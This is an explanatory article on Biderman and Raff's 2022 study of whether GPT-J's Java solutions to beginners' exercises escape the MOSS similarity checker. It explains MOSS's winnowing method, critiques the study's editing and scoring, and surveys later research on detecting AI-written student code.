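# Stella Biderman and Edward Raff's 2022 study of GPT-J and the MOSS plagiarism detector

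## What did Biderman and Raff study, and how does MOSS work?

MOSS (Measure of Software Similarity) is a free Stanford University service that compares the programs students hand in for an assignment and ranks the pairs that share the most code. Programming teachers have used it since the 1990s to look for copied homework. In *Fooling MOSS Detection with Pretrained Language Models*, Stella Biderman and Edward Raff (2022) asked whether a student could get past MOSS by handing in code from a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They gave introductory exercises to GPT-J, a free model, without any worked examples, and reported that its programs did not look suspicious in MOSS's results.

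Both authors worked at Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm, and Biderman was also at EleutherAI, the loose research collective behind GPT-J. The study began as coursework for a class on educational technology in Georgia Tech's online master's programme in computer science, according to a notice on the university's website, *OMSCS Student Stella Biderman's AI Research from EdTech Course Featured in News*. The course page, Georgia Tech's *CS 6460*, describes a class without lectures in which students propose a tool or a piece of research and finish with a "publication-ready paper". The origin shows in the study's question, which is a teacher's question about what a student in their course could do with readily available tools.

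Biderman and Raff posted the paper on 19 January 2022 as "Neural Language Models are Effective Plagiarists". In a revision on 7 September, they gave it its present title and changed the abstract's description of MOSS from "plagiarism detection tool" to "software similarity and plagiarism detection tool". The paper appeared that October in the proceedings of CIKM, a computer science conference on information and knowledge management. The new description is slightly better because MOSS measures only similarity. The new title is arguably less careful than the old one, since "fooling" wrongly suggests that MOSS is designed to detect machine-written code.

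### GPT-J and the reason for choosing it

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or symbols. The user supplies the opening text, called a prompt. GPT-J computes the probability that each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary comes next, picks one and adds it to the text. It writes a short program by repeating these steps many times. It does not look up a stored solution, although it can reproduce passages of its training data word for word, which researchers call memorization.

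EleutherAI's model card, *GPT-J 6B*, lists the model's size as just over six billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. EleutherAI trained the model on 402 billion tokens from the Pile, its own 825-gigabyte collection of text. GPT-J can handle 2,048 tokens of combined prompt and output, which is more than enough for a beginner's exercise. Its developers never tuned it to follow instructions, as OpenAI later did with ChatGPT, so strictly speaking it continues a text rather than answering a request. According to the card, the most likely next token is often not the one that makes the text accurate.

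GPT-J was not a strong model, even in 2022. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a passage, the card lists 66.1% for GPT-J and 78.9% for the largest GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. OpenAI's Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 trained on billions of lines of public source code, would have been the obvious choice for anyone who simply wanted the best programs, but OpenAI (2021) released it only in a private beta. Anyone could use GPT-J, because its makers had published it as open source with a public web interface, as Clark (2021) reported in *Import AI 253*, his newsletter on AI research.

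Biderman and Raff chose GPT-J over Codex because students could get access to it. Biderman told VentureBeat, for its article *Could AI be used to cheat on programming tests*, that the paper's main goal was to place GPT-J's abilities in "a realistic threat model for plagiarism in an education setting". A threat model describes who might misuse something and with what means. Here the imagined student has access to GPT-J and knows very little computer science. A result with Codex would have been less relevant to that student, who might never have got past the waiting list.

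If a weak model can write programs that run, it is fair to infer that a stronger one can too. It is less clear that a stronger model would also escape a similarity check, since it might produce the textbook solution more often and so resemble other students' work more closely. GPT-J was also a practical choice. Biderman knew the model well (EleutherAI credits her among the people who converted it for a widely used software library), and anyone can still download it and rerun the experiment, whereas OpenAI deprecated the original Codex models in March 2023.

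### From program text to fingerprints

The public account of how MOSS works comes from *Winnowing* (2003), a paper by Schleimer, Wilkerson and Alex Aiken, the computer scientist who runs the service. The MOSS website still links to it. Biderman and Raff mistakenly describe MOSS as open-source. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) lists it as closed-source, so outsiders cannot inspect the current code.

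MOSS first removes details that should not count as differences. In ordinary prose, these are spaces, punctuation and capitalization. Schleimer and colleagues give the example of a line from a 1963 pop song, "A do run run run, a do run run", which becomes the 21 characters *adorunrunrunadorunrun*. In programs, variable names should not matter either, and Schleimer's team found that replacing them all with a single constant worked as well as a more elaborate scheme in early versions of MOSS.

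The next step cuts this string into k-grams, that is, every run of k consecutive characters, each run starting one character further along. With k = 5 the song yields *adoru*, *dorun*, *orunr*, *runru* and so on, 17 in all. A hash function then turns each k-gram into a number, always the same number for the same k-gram. For illustration the paper assigns these:

*adoru* 77, *dorun* 74, *orunr* 42, *runru* 17, *unrun* 98, *nrunr* 50, *runru* 17, *unrun* 98, *nruna* 8, *runad* 88, *unado* 67, *nador* 39, *adoru* 77, *dorun* 74, *orunr* 42, *runru* 17, *unrun* 98

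The number 17 turns up three times because *runru* does.

If two files share a hash, they almost certainly share the k-gram too. Indexing every hash would make the index larger than the documents, so MOSS keeps a selection, called fingerprints. It has to make the same selection from a copied passage wherever the passage appears. Keeping every fourth hash doesn't work, because one extra character at the top of a file shifts the count for everything below it. An older method keeps the hashes divisible by some number p. Shifting doesn't affect this method, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular passage will have a fingerprint. In a collection of half a million web pages, with p = 50, Schleimer and colleagues found a stretch of over 29,900 characters without a fingerprint, so the method would have missed any copying inside it.

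Winnowing is their remedy. Slide a window of w consecutive hashes along the sequence, one step at a time, and in each window keep the smallest hash; if there is a tie, keep the rightmost. With w = 4 the song has 14 windows. The first contains 77, 74, 42 and 17, so 17 stays. The following two windows still contain that same 17 as their smallest number and add nothing new. In the fourth window (17, 98, 50, 17) there is a tie, and the rule takes the 17 on the right. The whole run goes like this:

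| Windows | Hash kept | Its place in the sequence | The 5-gram behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 17 | 4th | *runru* |
| 4 and 5 | 17 | 7th | *runru* |
| 6 to 9 | 8 | 9th | *nruna* |
| 10 to 12 | 39 | 12th | *nador* |
| 13 and 14 | 17 | 16th | *runru* |

The fingerprints are 17, 17, 8, 39, 17, each stored with its position. MOSS used a slight variant called robust winnowing, which breaks ties by keeping the hash selected in the previous window. It selects the same five fingerprints in this example.

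Two neighbouring windows together span w + 1 hashes. If the smallest is in the interior, both windows contain and choose it, so the second window adds no fingerprint. The second window adds one only if the smallest hash is at the far left, which only the first window contains, or at the far right, which only the second contains. For random hashes the chance of that is 2/(w + 1), which is also the average share of hashes that winnowing keeps. In the web-page experiment, with w = 100, the formula predicts 1.980% and the measured share was 1.986%. Schleimer and colleagues also proved that no rule based only on the contents of each window can keep a share below 1.5/(w + 1), which leaves little room for improvement.

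### The guarantee, and its limits

Unlike the older method, winnowing guarantees that two files sharing a stretch of at least w + k − 1 characters also share at least one fingerprint. A stretch of n characters contains n − k + 1 complete k-grams, so a stretch of w + k − 1 characters contains exactly w, enough to fill one window. Because the characters are the same in both files, the hashes in that window are too. Winnowing selects a hash using only the contents of the window, so it selects the same one in both files.

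In the song, the threshold is 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 characters. The 8-character string *adorunru* occurs twice, once at the start and once in the second half. Each time, its four hashes are 77, 74, 42 and 17, and winnowing keeps the 17 (the first and last rows of the table). The same is true when the two occurrences are in different files.

MOSS is designed to ignore matches shorter than k characters, because these are mostly idioms that every programmer uses. A match of between k and w + k − 2 characters may leave a common fingerprint, but isn't guaranteed to. The values in the song example are only illustrative. For the web pages, the authors set k = 50 and w = 100, which guarantees that MOSS detects any match of at least 149 characters. They report from informal trials that each kind of document has a fairly sharp value of k at which reported matches are likely to be copying, and that a slightly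 smaller value lets in many obvious false alarms.

After fingerprinting the files, MOSS builds an index that maps each fingerprint to the files and line numbers where it occurs. It then looks up each file's fingerprints in the index and groups the matches by pair of files. It ranks the pairs by how many fingerprints they share and reports the largest matches, with the common passages highlighted. Matches with code that the instructor handed out would dominate this list, so MOSS fingerprints that code too, under a special label, and discards any match with it.

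### What a match means

MOSS measures only the text that two files share and doesn't estimate who or what wrote them. If a program overlaps with nothing else in the batch, MOSS reports nothing about it, whether the student wrote it alone, paid somebody for it or got it from a language model. Overlap between two programs may come from copying, a common source, or an exercise so small that there are only a few sensible ways to solve it.

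In 2003 Schleimer and colleagues wrote that no MOSS user had ever reported a false positive, and that they had traced every false negative to a bug or a user's misunderstanding. They defined a false positive as two different strings that happened to get the same hash, and a false negative as a shared string that the system missed. By these definitions, MOSS makes no error when it doesn't flag a program newly composed by GPT-J.

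Stanford's *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, the service's own web page, states that MOSS "has no way of knowing why codes are similar" and that "it is a misuse of Moss to rely solely on the similarity scores". The scores are for comparing pairs of programs within a batch to see which ones stand out. A person then has to read the highlighted code and decide whether it was plagiarized, and the case for plagiarism should stand on its own, regardless of how the code was flagged. There is therefore no fixed score above which a program counts as copied, which matters when interpreting the scores that Biderman and Raff report.

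Interpreting MOSS's results takes work. *PasteTrace* (2025) evaluated another detection tool with students in two introductory courses at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, and the researchers inspected every pair that MOSS returned. They needed a separate category, "minor link", for matches containing only code that the problem would naturally make similar. One would expect many such matches in beginners' exercises.

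MOSS matters as a test case because so many people use it. It had several thousand users in 2003. Biderman and Raff cite over 300,000 active accounts in 2020, slightly overstating their source. Devore-McDonald and Berger (2020) give roughly 300,000 current accounts and attribute the figure to Aiken in 2018. Accounts are a loose measure of use, since anyone, not just teaching staff, may now register. But demand is clearly high. Stanford moved the server to a larger machine in April 2020, when courses went online, and in November 2022 began enforcing a limit of 100 submissions a day per user because robots were sending tens of thousands of jobs daily.

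Devore-McDonald and Berger had already shown in 2020 that disguised copies could escape MOSS. A teacher might still find the original of such a copy and compare the two, but a program that GPT-J writes from scratch has no original.

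## Could GPT-J complete introductory programming assignments?

GPT-J could complete most of the assignments, but not reliably and usually only with help. Biderman and Raff collected 105 outputs, 15 for each of seven beginners' exercises, and judged 31 correct after at most light editing, including 11 that needed no correction. More than half of the 105 outputs were not programs.

### The exercises and the dataset

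In *Source Code Plagiarism Detection in Academia with Information Retrieval* (2019), Karnalim, Budi and colleagues published 467 Java files so that researchers could compare plagiarism detectors on the same material. The files cover seven exercises, each with an original solution from a textbook and 15 independent solutions by teaching assistants who saw only the assignment. Nine assistants acting as plagiarists wrote disguised copies. They saw only the original solution, so they had to copy it.

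Biderman and Raff report 49 to 54 copies per exercise. Six of the exercises have 51 to 54, but the first has only 40. Karnalim and colleagues dropped copies that strayed too far from the type of disguise they had asked for, and the first exercise, which prints one line five times, is presumably too simple to allow fine distinctions between types.

The types of disguise follow a scale that Faidhi and Robinson published in 1987. Level 0 is a verbatim copy, which the dataset leaves out. Mirza and Joy (2015) list the other levels as changed comments (1), changed names (2), changed declarations (3), added statements or variables (4), restructured selection statements (5) and changed decision logic (6). Each level may also include the changes from the levels below it. A level 1 copy differs from the original in things like comments and spacing, which the detectors that Karnalim's team tested strip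 out before comparing programs. A level 6 copy reaches its result by different logic. According to Biderman and Raff, level 6 copies can consistently fool human graders.

The exercises are small. The easiest is to print "Welcome to Java" five times, and the hardest is to add up the diagonal of a 4 × 4 matrix. The ones in between are to find the area and volume of a cylinder, calculate body mass index (BMI), make a table converting miles to kilometres, reverse the digits of a number, and reverse a list of ten numbers. The digit and matrix exercises also require the student to write a method (a named block of code that the rest of the program can call) with a specified name.

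### The assumed student and the procedure

Biderman and Raff assume a student who knows very little programming but can run a program, read the error message and search the web for it. They think this is realistic because running code is one of the first things a course teaches. A student can therefore find out that a machine-written program doesn't run before handing it in, whereas a student who submits a machine-written essay finds out whether it is any good when the grade arrives.

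Biderman and Raff pasted each assignment, typeset in LaTeX, into EleutherAI's public web page for GPT-J. LaTeX is common in the mathematics and computer science texts among the model's training data. They say they changed only the opening words, to "Write a Java program". In a side test with 35 outputs per wording, GPT-J wrote Java 4 times when the prompt named no language and 13 times when it named Java. They left the site's two settings at their defaults. The temperature of 0.8 made the model favour likely tokens somewhat more than its raw probabilities would, and the top-p of 0.9 restricted it to the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability.

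The web page returned a limited amount of text at a time, so Biderman and Raff used a button that sent the prompt and the output back for GPT-J to continue. A single generation could take several clicks. They stopped when they seemed to have a complete program, or after five responses in a row without code.

They then edited the code as they thought their student would. They added missing import statements (lines that make Java's standard libraries available), fixed simple syntax errors and off-by-one errors, and removed "obvious" mistakes. One program for the list exercise counted down from position 10 to position 1 in a list whose positions run from 0 to 9, so it would have crashed as soon as it tried to print. They fixed it by changing only the two limits.

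### What came back

| Exercise | Correct after editing | Of these, no correction needed | Partial | Wrong | In C | Not code | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Print a line five times | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1.9 |
| 2. Cylinder | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 3. BMI | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 4. Miles to kilometres | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 11 | none in 15 |
| 5. Reverse the digits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
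| 6. Reverse ten numbers | 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 7. Matrix diagonal | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| All | 31 | 11 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 56 | 3.4 |

The last column is the number of generations divided by the number of successes. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, a student needs 1/p attempts on average. On the matrix exercise p is 3/15, so the average is five attempts. The chance of at least one success within five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The digit-reversal exercise had one success in 15 attempts, but a rate based on a single success could easily be several times too high or too low.

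GPT-J's most common failure was not writing a program at all. Excluding the 56 outputs without code and the four in C, 31 of the remaining 45 were correct after editing. The 56 look typical of a model that continues a text instead of following an instruction. Some repeat the assignment, some add further exercises in the same style, and some turn into a forum post by a student who is stuck. The prompts probably contributed, because they had no marker between the question and the answer. Biderman and Raff omitted one to stay close to the original assignments, and they note that GPT-J sometimes continued the question as a result.

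GPT-J's zero on the conversion table exercise needs careful interpretation. The paper's appendix reproduces the outputs with their prompts, and the last five prompts for this exercise lack the word "Java". Those five produced both of the exercise's C programs and the one output marked wrong, which is in JavaScript. The other ten attempts used the intended prompt, and nine of them contained no code while one was partly correct. A model that solved the exercise a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. The task is not obviously harder than the neighbouring exercises, so GPT-J may have been unlucky.

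### How light was the editing?

One of the cylinder programs shows how much could count as a light correction. GPT-J first added a requirement to the assignment, that the file be named "CylinderArea.java", and then named its program to match. The program takes a radius r and a length L, and computes the area as πr² and the volume as 2πrL. The correct formulas are 2πr² + 2πrL for the surface area and πr²L for the volume. For a radius of 3 and a length of 10, the program would print an area of about 28 and a volume of about 188, instead of about 245 and 283. Biderman and Raff added a missing import, replaced both formulas and marked the program correct.

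Biderman and Raff argue in their defence that the assignment did not supply the formulas and that a student could easily look them up. This is partly fair, since looking up a formula takes no knowledge of programming, but the student first has to notice that something is wrong. Unlike a missing import, a wrong formula produces no error message to search for, and the program runs and prints two plausible numbers. With a radius of 2, the wrong volume formula even gives the right answer. The edit is small, but it requires more than the assumed student's method of running the code and searching for the error.

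The defence also has a factual problem, because Karnalim and colleagues did supply formulas with this exercise and the prompt left them out. The formulas define the area as the radius squared times 3.14159, and the volume as that area times the length. "Area" here means the area of the base, as it does in Liang's solution to the same problem in *Introduction to Programming Using Python 3*. The dataset's original solutions come from an earlier textbook by Liang. By this definition, GPT-J's area was right and only its volume was wrong, while the edited program prints the wrong area. Another of the six cylinder programs had both formulas right by the dataset's definition and needed only an import, yet its area formula was replaced too.

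As printed in the appendix, the edited version would not compile either. Its new area formula uses a variable, *rad*, that the program never declares. Another of the cylinder programs uses that name, so Biderman and Raff may have pasted the formula from there. Three of the other five edited cylinder programs also contain errors that would stop them from compiling. A student would fix these errors quickly with the compiler's help, but they suggest that nobody ran the printed versions.

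A program for the matrix exercise needed heavier repairs because GPT-J's version read no input and added up the first column instead of the diagonal. Biderman and Raff classed these faults as miscellaneous and counted the repaired program as one of the exercise's three successes. Without it, the average rises from 5 attempts per success to 7.5.

### Programs that needed no correction

Biderman and Raff write that GPT-J can produce a solution needing no editing for six of the seven exercises. Their table shows such solutions for only five, with none for the cylinder or conversion table exercises. The labels in the appendix match this, with 11 programs across five exercises marked as unchanged.

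Some of those 11 labels are too generous. One BMI program never reports whether the person is underweight, normal, overweight or obese. One list program reads twenty numbers and discards every other one, and another prints the ten numbers in their original order. A matrix program labelled as unchanged has an edit to a line that used an undeclared variable. Two more programs, one for the digits and one for the matrix, give the right output but don't use the method the assignment requires, so a student could lose marks. The other five, on exercises 1, 3 and 6, fully meet the assignment as GPT-J wrote them.

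This weakens the claim about unedited solutions more than the broader claim that GPT-J was useful to a cheating student. A student who runs the list program can see that the numbers are not reversed and ask GPT-J for another program. Some of the human-written files also have minor output errors, which Karnalim and colleagues kept because real submissions have them, although they checked that every file compiles.

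Biderman and Raff acknowledge two technical limits, the small number of generations and the lack of experiments with prompts. They also had no evidence that a student could keep relying on GPT-J in more advanced courses. The student in the study is imaginary, and no instructor graded the programs, so Biderman and Raff's statement that the programs would earn full marks rests on their own judgement. Generous marking makes GPT-J look better than it was, but the bare prompts probably make it look worse, since a real student who got a forum post instead of a program would have tried another wording.

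## Did MOSS miss GPT-J's code, and can such code be detected another way?

MOSS gave most of GPT-J's programs low similarity scores, but this is weaker evidence of a flaw in MOSS than the word "fooling" suggests, because MOSS also had trouble telling disguised copies from honest work on exercises this short. In later studies, similarity tools detected some code from newer models once enough students used those models, and course staff found more by examining students' coding style and working history. Detecting generated code from a single finished program remains much harder.

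### The scores

Biderman and Raff report one MOSS score, presumably an average, for each kind of program on each exercise. The score measures similarity to the original solution on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Exercise | Level 1 copies | Level 6 copies | Independent solutions | GPT-J | Correct GPT-J programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Print a line five times | 1.000 | 0.357 | 0.512 | 0.691 | 8 |
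| 2. Cylinder | 0.995 | 0.652 | 0.811 | 0.492 | 6 |
| 3. BMI | 0.996 | 0.653 | 0.872 | 0.573 | 5 |
| 4. Miles to kilometres | 0.975 | 0.689 | 0.439 | none | 0 |
| 5. Reverse the digits | 0.964 | 0.459 | 0.440 | 0.440 | 1 |
| 6. Reverse ten numbers | 0.930 | 0.462 | 0.644 | 0.266 | 8 |
| 7. Matrix diagonal | 0.977 | 0.726 | 0.798 | 0.669 | 3 |
| Mean, leaving out exercise 4 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.52 | |

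GPT-J scored below the independent solutions on four exercises and level with them on the digits exercise, where the figure comes from a single program. On the first exercise it scored higher than they did, 0.691 to 0.512, so its programs were closer to the textbook's than the teaching assistants' were. Printing a line five times leaves little room for variety, and a model that favours likely tokens will tend to write the most common version, which may well be the textbook's. According to Biderman and Raff, GPT-J's programs rated much like independent solutions and the most sophisticated copies, which fits the other five exercises better than the first.

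Biderman and Raff's editing may have lowered the cylinder score slightly. If MOSS compared the edited versions, the replacement formulas made the code a little less like the original than GPT-J's unedited output was.

### Was MOSS fooled?

Biderman and Raff write that none of the correct programs "stood out as potential plagiarisms". They name no score at which a program would have stood out, and MOSS's maintainers warn against relying on scores alone. Their claim is therefore that GPT-J's programs scored about as low as programs that nobody had copied.

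That comparison is informative only if MOSS can tell copies from independent solutions to the same exercises. It could detect barely altered copies, which averaged 0.98. But in five of the seven exercises, level 6 copies scored lower than independent solutions, so a teacher working down from the highest scores would have reached independent work first. On the BMI exercise, even level 2 copies, which change little more than names and comments, scored 0.874, while independent solutions scored 0.872. When independent solutions score that high, GPT-J's lower score of 0.573 is not much of an achievement.

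Other studies have found the same problem with short programs. Hicks, Shi and colleagues, in *An Approach to Detect Abnormal Submissions for CodeWorkout Dataset*, ran MOSS on exercises that students had completed before 2021, some with solutions of only ten lines. Most submissions looked very similar. Students could have 93% of their solutions match with no other sign of cheating, and the researchers concluded that no threshold would be reasonable. Pang, Vahid and Denzler (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Metrics for Programming Cheat Detection*, also describe many highly similar pairs in the early weeks of their introductory course that were probably not due to copying.

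Maisch, Schmid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Criminal Minds* that similarity checking works better when honest students are likely to solve a task in different ways. They chose such a task for their experiment, a text-based board game whose solutions were about 340 to 380 lines of Java. First-year volunteers at a German and a Swedish university tried to disguise copied solutions, and few succeeded. Biderman and Raff's exercises are at the other extreme, where honest students are likely to write similar solutions.

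Biderman and Raff's table also leaves out the ranking of all the pairs in a batch that a teacher would see. It gives only the similarity to one textbook solution, which a student might never have seen. A GPT-J program could score low on that measure and still closely match a classmate's program.

A more basic objection is that MOSS has no source to match a newly written program against, so a low score is the correct result. Biderman and Raff accepted this in a footnote to the January 2022 version, writing that their result "should not be seen as a failure in design".

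Biderman and Raff's better argument is about how schools use MOSS. The student in their scenario is "plagiarizing the model itself, rather than a human being", and passes if the school treats MOSS as its sole or primary check for cheating. This argument is persuasive, but it follows from how fingerprinting works and would hold whatever the exact scores in the table were.

### Did GPT-J's programs resemble one another?

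If several students use the same model and its programs are alike, MOSS will match their submissions with each other even though nobody copied from a classmate. Biderman and Raff report, however, that MOSS did not rate GPT-J's programs as notably similar to one another, and that a clustering algorithm, which sorts items into groups by similarity, failed to separate them from the rest of the dataset. They infer from this that a teacher who had samples of GPT-J's work could not use them to find more of it.

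The test was small. The 31 correct programs make only 84 pairs in which both programs solve the same exercise, and two-thirds of those pairs come from exercises 1 and 6. The paper also gives no error rate for the clustering.

Biderman and Raff used a method called Isomap to map the programs by their MOSS scores. Isomap links each program to its n most similar neighbours and measures the distance between any two programs along the shortest route through these links. It then places the programs on a flat map so that the distances between them match the route lengths as closely as possible. They drew the map twice, with n = 10 and n = 100. Solutions to the same exercise cluster together, weakly disguised copies lie near their original, and level 6 copies lie further out.

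GPT-J's programs lie "predominantly in their own independent area" or near the independent solutions. This seems to conflict with the abstract, which describes GPT-J's code as "lacking any particular tells" that future detection techniques might use. If machine-written programs have their own region, a detector could look for programs that fall in it.

Biderman and Raff argue that the human programs are an unrepresentative sample. The independent solutions do not cover all the ways a person might solve an exercise, and people from one course share teachers and study groups. A detector trained on these programs would probably fail elsewhere, because other people's programs might fall close to GPT-J's, where this sample has none.

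This is a fair reason to doubt both that a detector would work and that GPT-J's code has no telltale signs. The sample includes no beginners, since teaching assistants wrote the independent solutions. The map also leaves out much of what a reader would call style, because MOSS discards spacing and variable names before comparing programs. Biderman and Raff's evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that GPT-J's programs had no common structure that MOSS could detect in a small sample.

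### The search for memorized code

A program that matches no other submission in the class may still be copied from the model's training data. Biderman and Raff searched that data for exact matches of 20 tokens or more and report finding neither the exercises nor the code GPT-J wrote for them.

Taken literally, the result is surprising. Many beginners' Java programs open with the same two standard lines, one declaring the main method and the other setting up keyboard input, which together come to about 20 tokens. Several of GPT-J's programs contain these lines, and many posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow, which is part of the training data, must contain them too. The search presumably ignored such boilerplate.

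On that reading, the search makes it unlikely that GPT-J recited whole solutions word for word, but it does not rule out near copies. A memorized program with one variable renamed throughout might contain no unbroken run of 20 matching tokens, and an exact search would also miss a solution that GPT-J had seen in another programming language. The dataset's original solutions come from a textbook, so the same exercises may well appear in the training data in different words, which an exact search would not find either.

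Biderman and Raff conclude that teachers cannot stop students from using GPT-J by writing new questions. The search does not establish this, because it shows only that the exact wording was new to the model, but reversing a list is one of the most familiar tasks in programming. The conclusion is probably still right for beginners' courses, since almost any short exercise resembles many existing ones.

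### Similarity tools and ChatGPT

An early test with ChatGPT gave a similar result to the GPT-J study. Taylor, Blair and colleagues ran ChatGPT's solutions through MOSS for *Plagiarism in Entry-Level Computer Science Courses Using ChatGPT* (2023). Dickey's *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) reports that the ChatGPT programs were less similar to students' programs than the students' programs were to each other, and that the ChatGPT programs did not stand out in a mixed batch.

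How well MOSS detects machine-written code depends on how many students use the model. Wang, Akins and colleagues (2023), in *Student Mastery or AI Deception?*, collected 50 student submissions and 50 ChatGPT solutions from two introductory courses. They ran batches of 100 submissions through MOSS and JPlag, another widely used similarity tool, and varied ChatGPT's share from 5% to 50%. They counted a program as machine-written if its closest match was a ChatGPT solution and the similarity exceeded 70% for MOSS or 90% for JPlag. At a share of 5%, both tools missed many of the ChatGPT programs. At 50%, both tools did much better, because when enough people ask ChatGPT the same question, some of them get similar answers.

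Biderman and Raff had at most eight correct programs per exercise, so they were closer to the 5% case and might have missed the same effect. But the test by Wang and colleagues made detection easier than it would be in a classroom, because their rule works only if someone already knows which programs came from ChatGPT, and a teacher usually doesn't.

A teacher can work around this by generating some solutions and adding them to the batch. Dickey, who teaches competitive programming at Purdue University, adds four or five solutions from two or three AI sources and says that this "catches a decent percentage of people". Dickey reports no measured detection rate, but this experience goes against Biderman and Raff's expectation that samples of a model's work would not help.

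Student submissions have also changed in ways consistent with many students consulting the same few models. Zuzarte-Reis, Tajdini and Verano Merino (2026), in *The Clash of Codes*, used JPlag to compare 1,614 submissions from two runs of a Python course at a Dutch university, one in 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and one in 2024. On the second of three assignments, the share of students whose program was identical to a classmate's fell from 61% to 1%, apparently because far fewer students were copying from each other. On the third, programs became more alike but not identical, with the median similarity to the closest classmate's program rising from 0.416 to 0.692.

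Zuzarte-Reis and colleagues also compared the 2024 submissions with solutions they had generated with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The median similarities for the three assignments were 0.643, 0.190 and 0.507. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers left out the 2022 class, which predated ChatGPT. That class would have shown how similar students' programs are to a model's when no student has used one. On the simple first assignment, the 2022 programs might have been nearly as similar as the 2024 ones. The researchers had no record of who used AI and make no causal claim.

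### AI-code detectors

An AI-code detector is meant to tell from the program itself whether a model wrote it. Tools made for prose do badly at this. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPTZero, which looks for unusually predictable text, rated ChatGPT's programs very unlikely to be machine-written, and less likely than the students' own work. That test had only 24 programs, but others have found much the same. Racovan, May and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, cite work by Pan and colleagues in which existing detectors were right about half the time, which is no better than chance when half the programs are machine-written. They also cite Argotty and Manrique, who found that the detectors that caught more machine-written code also wrongly flagged more human-written programs.

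Detectors built for code have done better in experiments. According to Racovan and colleagues, Ramachandra and colleagues trained one on a course whose assignments stayed the same and reached an F1 score of 0.98 to 0.99. (F1 combines the share of accusations that are right with the share of machine-written programs caught, and a perfect score is 1.) The detector was trained on particular models, and it may not work at another university. Zuzarte-Reis and colleagues cite MageCode, a detector by Pham and colleagues that reached up to 98.46% accuracy with under 1% false positives on more than 45,000 machine-written samples.

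If all 584 students in a course completed 13 assignments honestly, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would still flag about 76 of their 7,592 programs. Dickey wrote in May 2025 that every available detector either produced too many false positives or false negatives, or had been tested only on data too narrow to reveal them. *PasteTrace*, from June 2025, describes detectors aimed at a single model's output as unreliable, with a high false-positive rate.

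People are not reliable at spotting such code either. In Wang and colleagues' study, ten instructors and teaching assistants tried to tell 14 programs by ChatGPT from 18 by students. They were right 69% of the time on average and wrongly attributed 22% of the student programs, about four of the 18, to ChatGPT. Their F1 scores ranged from 40% to 100%, and those with more experience did better. Many looked at style, such as a consistently professional finish or methods the course had not yet taught.

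Those are signs of AI-generated code, but only someone who knows the course would recognize them. Racovan and colleagues cite a study by Denzler and colleagues that measured such signs by counting coding habits that depart from a class's style. The checks flagged 44% of ChatGPT's programs, but 26% of the submissions in a recent course also had high counts. Some of those students may have used ChatGPT, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

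Combining style with other evidence has worked better. *ChatGPT and Cheat Detection in CS1 Using a Program Autograding System* reports that automated tools could probably catch students who used ChatGPT in a first course, although its authors have ties to the vendor of such a tool. Pang and colleagues give firmer evidence from their own teaching. Over three terms with 300 students, they pursued 30 cases of cheating, most of them based on evidence other than similarity, and every accused student admitted cheating. The admissions confirm those 30 cases, but the number of missed cases is unknown.

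### Argus and six years of one course

The claim that machine-written code has no particular tells has held up poorly for newer models, at least where staff know what they have taught and can see how students worked. The largest body of evidence comes from Argus, a system that Racovan and colleagues built for a C programming course at Purdue. The course server saves versions of each student's program as the student works. Argus searches this history for features the course has not taught, style that departs from the course's conventions, and code added implausibly fast. It adds these signs up into a score that staff use to decide whose work to read first.

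The researchers ran Argus on 42,695 submissions from six spring semesters, all with the same instructor. The average score was 1.1 in 2020 and 0.5 in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. It was 1.8 in 2024, then rose to 4.2 in 2025 and 11.9 in 2026. The low early averages suggest that Argus rarely mistakes students' own code for a model's. But the highest scores in earlier semesters were 40 to 45, far above the 2026 average, and the researchers do not treat a high score as evidence of misconduct.

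In 2026, three staff members examined the students with the highest Argus scores and agreed on which cases had strong enough evidence to pursue. They flagged 267 of the 584 students who had taken the first exam, or 45.7%. Among the 150 students with the highest scores, only four cases had too little evidence. This result doesn't give a false-positive rate, because the reviewers knew that Argus had ranked these students highly and nobody independently established who had used AI.

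Supervised written exams provide a partial check. Flagged students averaged 61.9% and the others 73.5%. The correlation between Argus score and exam result was −0.537 in 2026, but slightly positive in 2020 and near zero in 2022 and 2023. If Argus only picked out the unusual code of weak students, the negative correlation should have appeared in the earlier years too. The exams therefore support the view that Argus detects reliance on AI across the class, but they cannot show whether a particular student relied on it.

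Staff ran MOSS on the same 2026 assignments and found an average of two or three suspicious pairs per assignment, far fewer than in earlier years. Less copying between classmates may explain some of that drop. Argus had more evidence than MOSS or Biderman and Raff did, because students' unfinished versions often contained more signs than the programs they handed in.

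## What did the authors conclude about teaching and misuse, and how was the paper received?

Biderman and Raff knew they were publishing a free way to cheat that common detection tools would miss, but they argued that GPT-J's limits kept the risk small and that courses could adapt by teaching with the model. Newer models have made the first argument outdated. The second has held up better as teaching advice than as a way to prevent cheating. Other researchers have mostly cited the paper for its finding that MOSS does not catch machine-written code.

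### The case for publishing

Biderman and Raff expected the paper to concern many readers, but thought it important to acknowledge the weaknesses it described. They had no evidence that GPT-J could carry a student into more advanced courses, and thought a student who depended on it would probably fail there or go back to another form of cheating. It also couldn't help during an in-person quiz or exam. They wrote that in their own teaching they follow up with students who have high grades in one part of a course and low grades in another. This can reveal misconduct, but also students with special needs that the course has not met.

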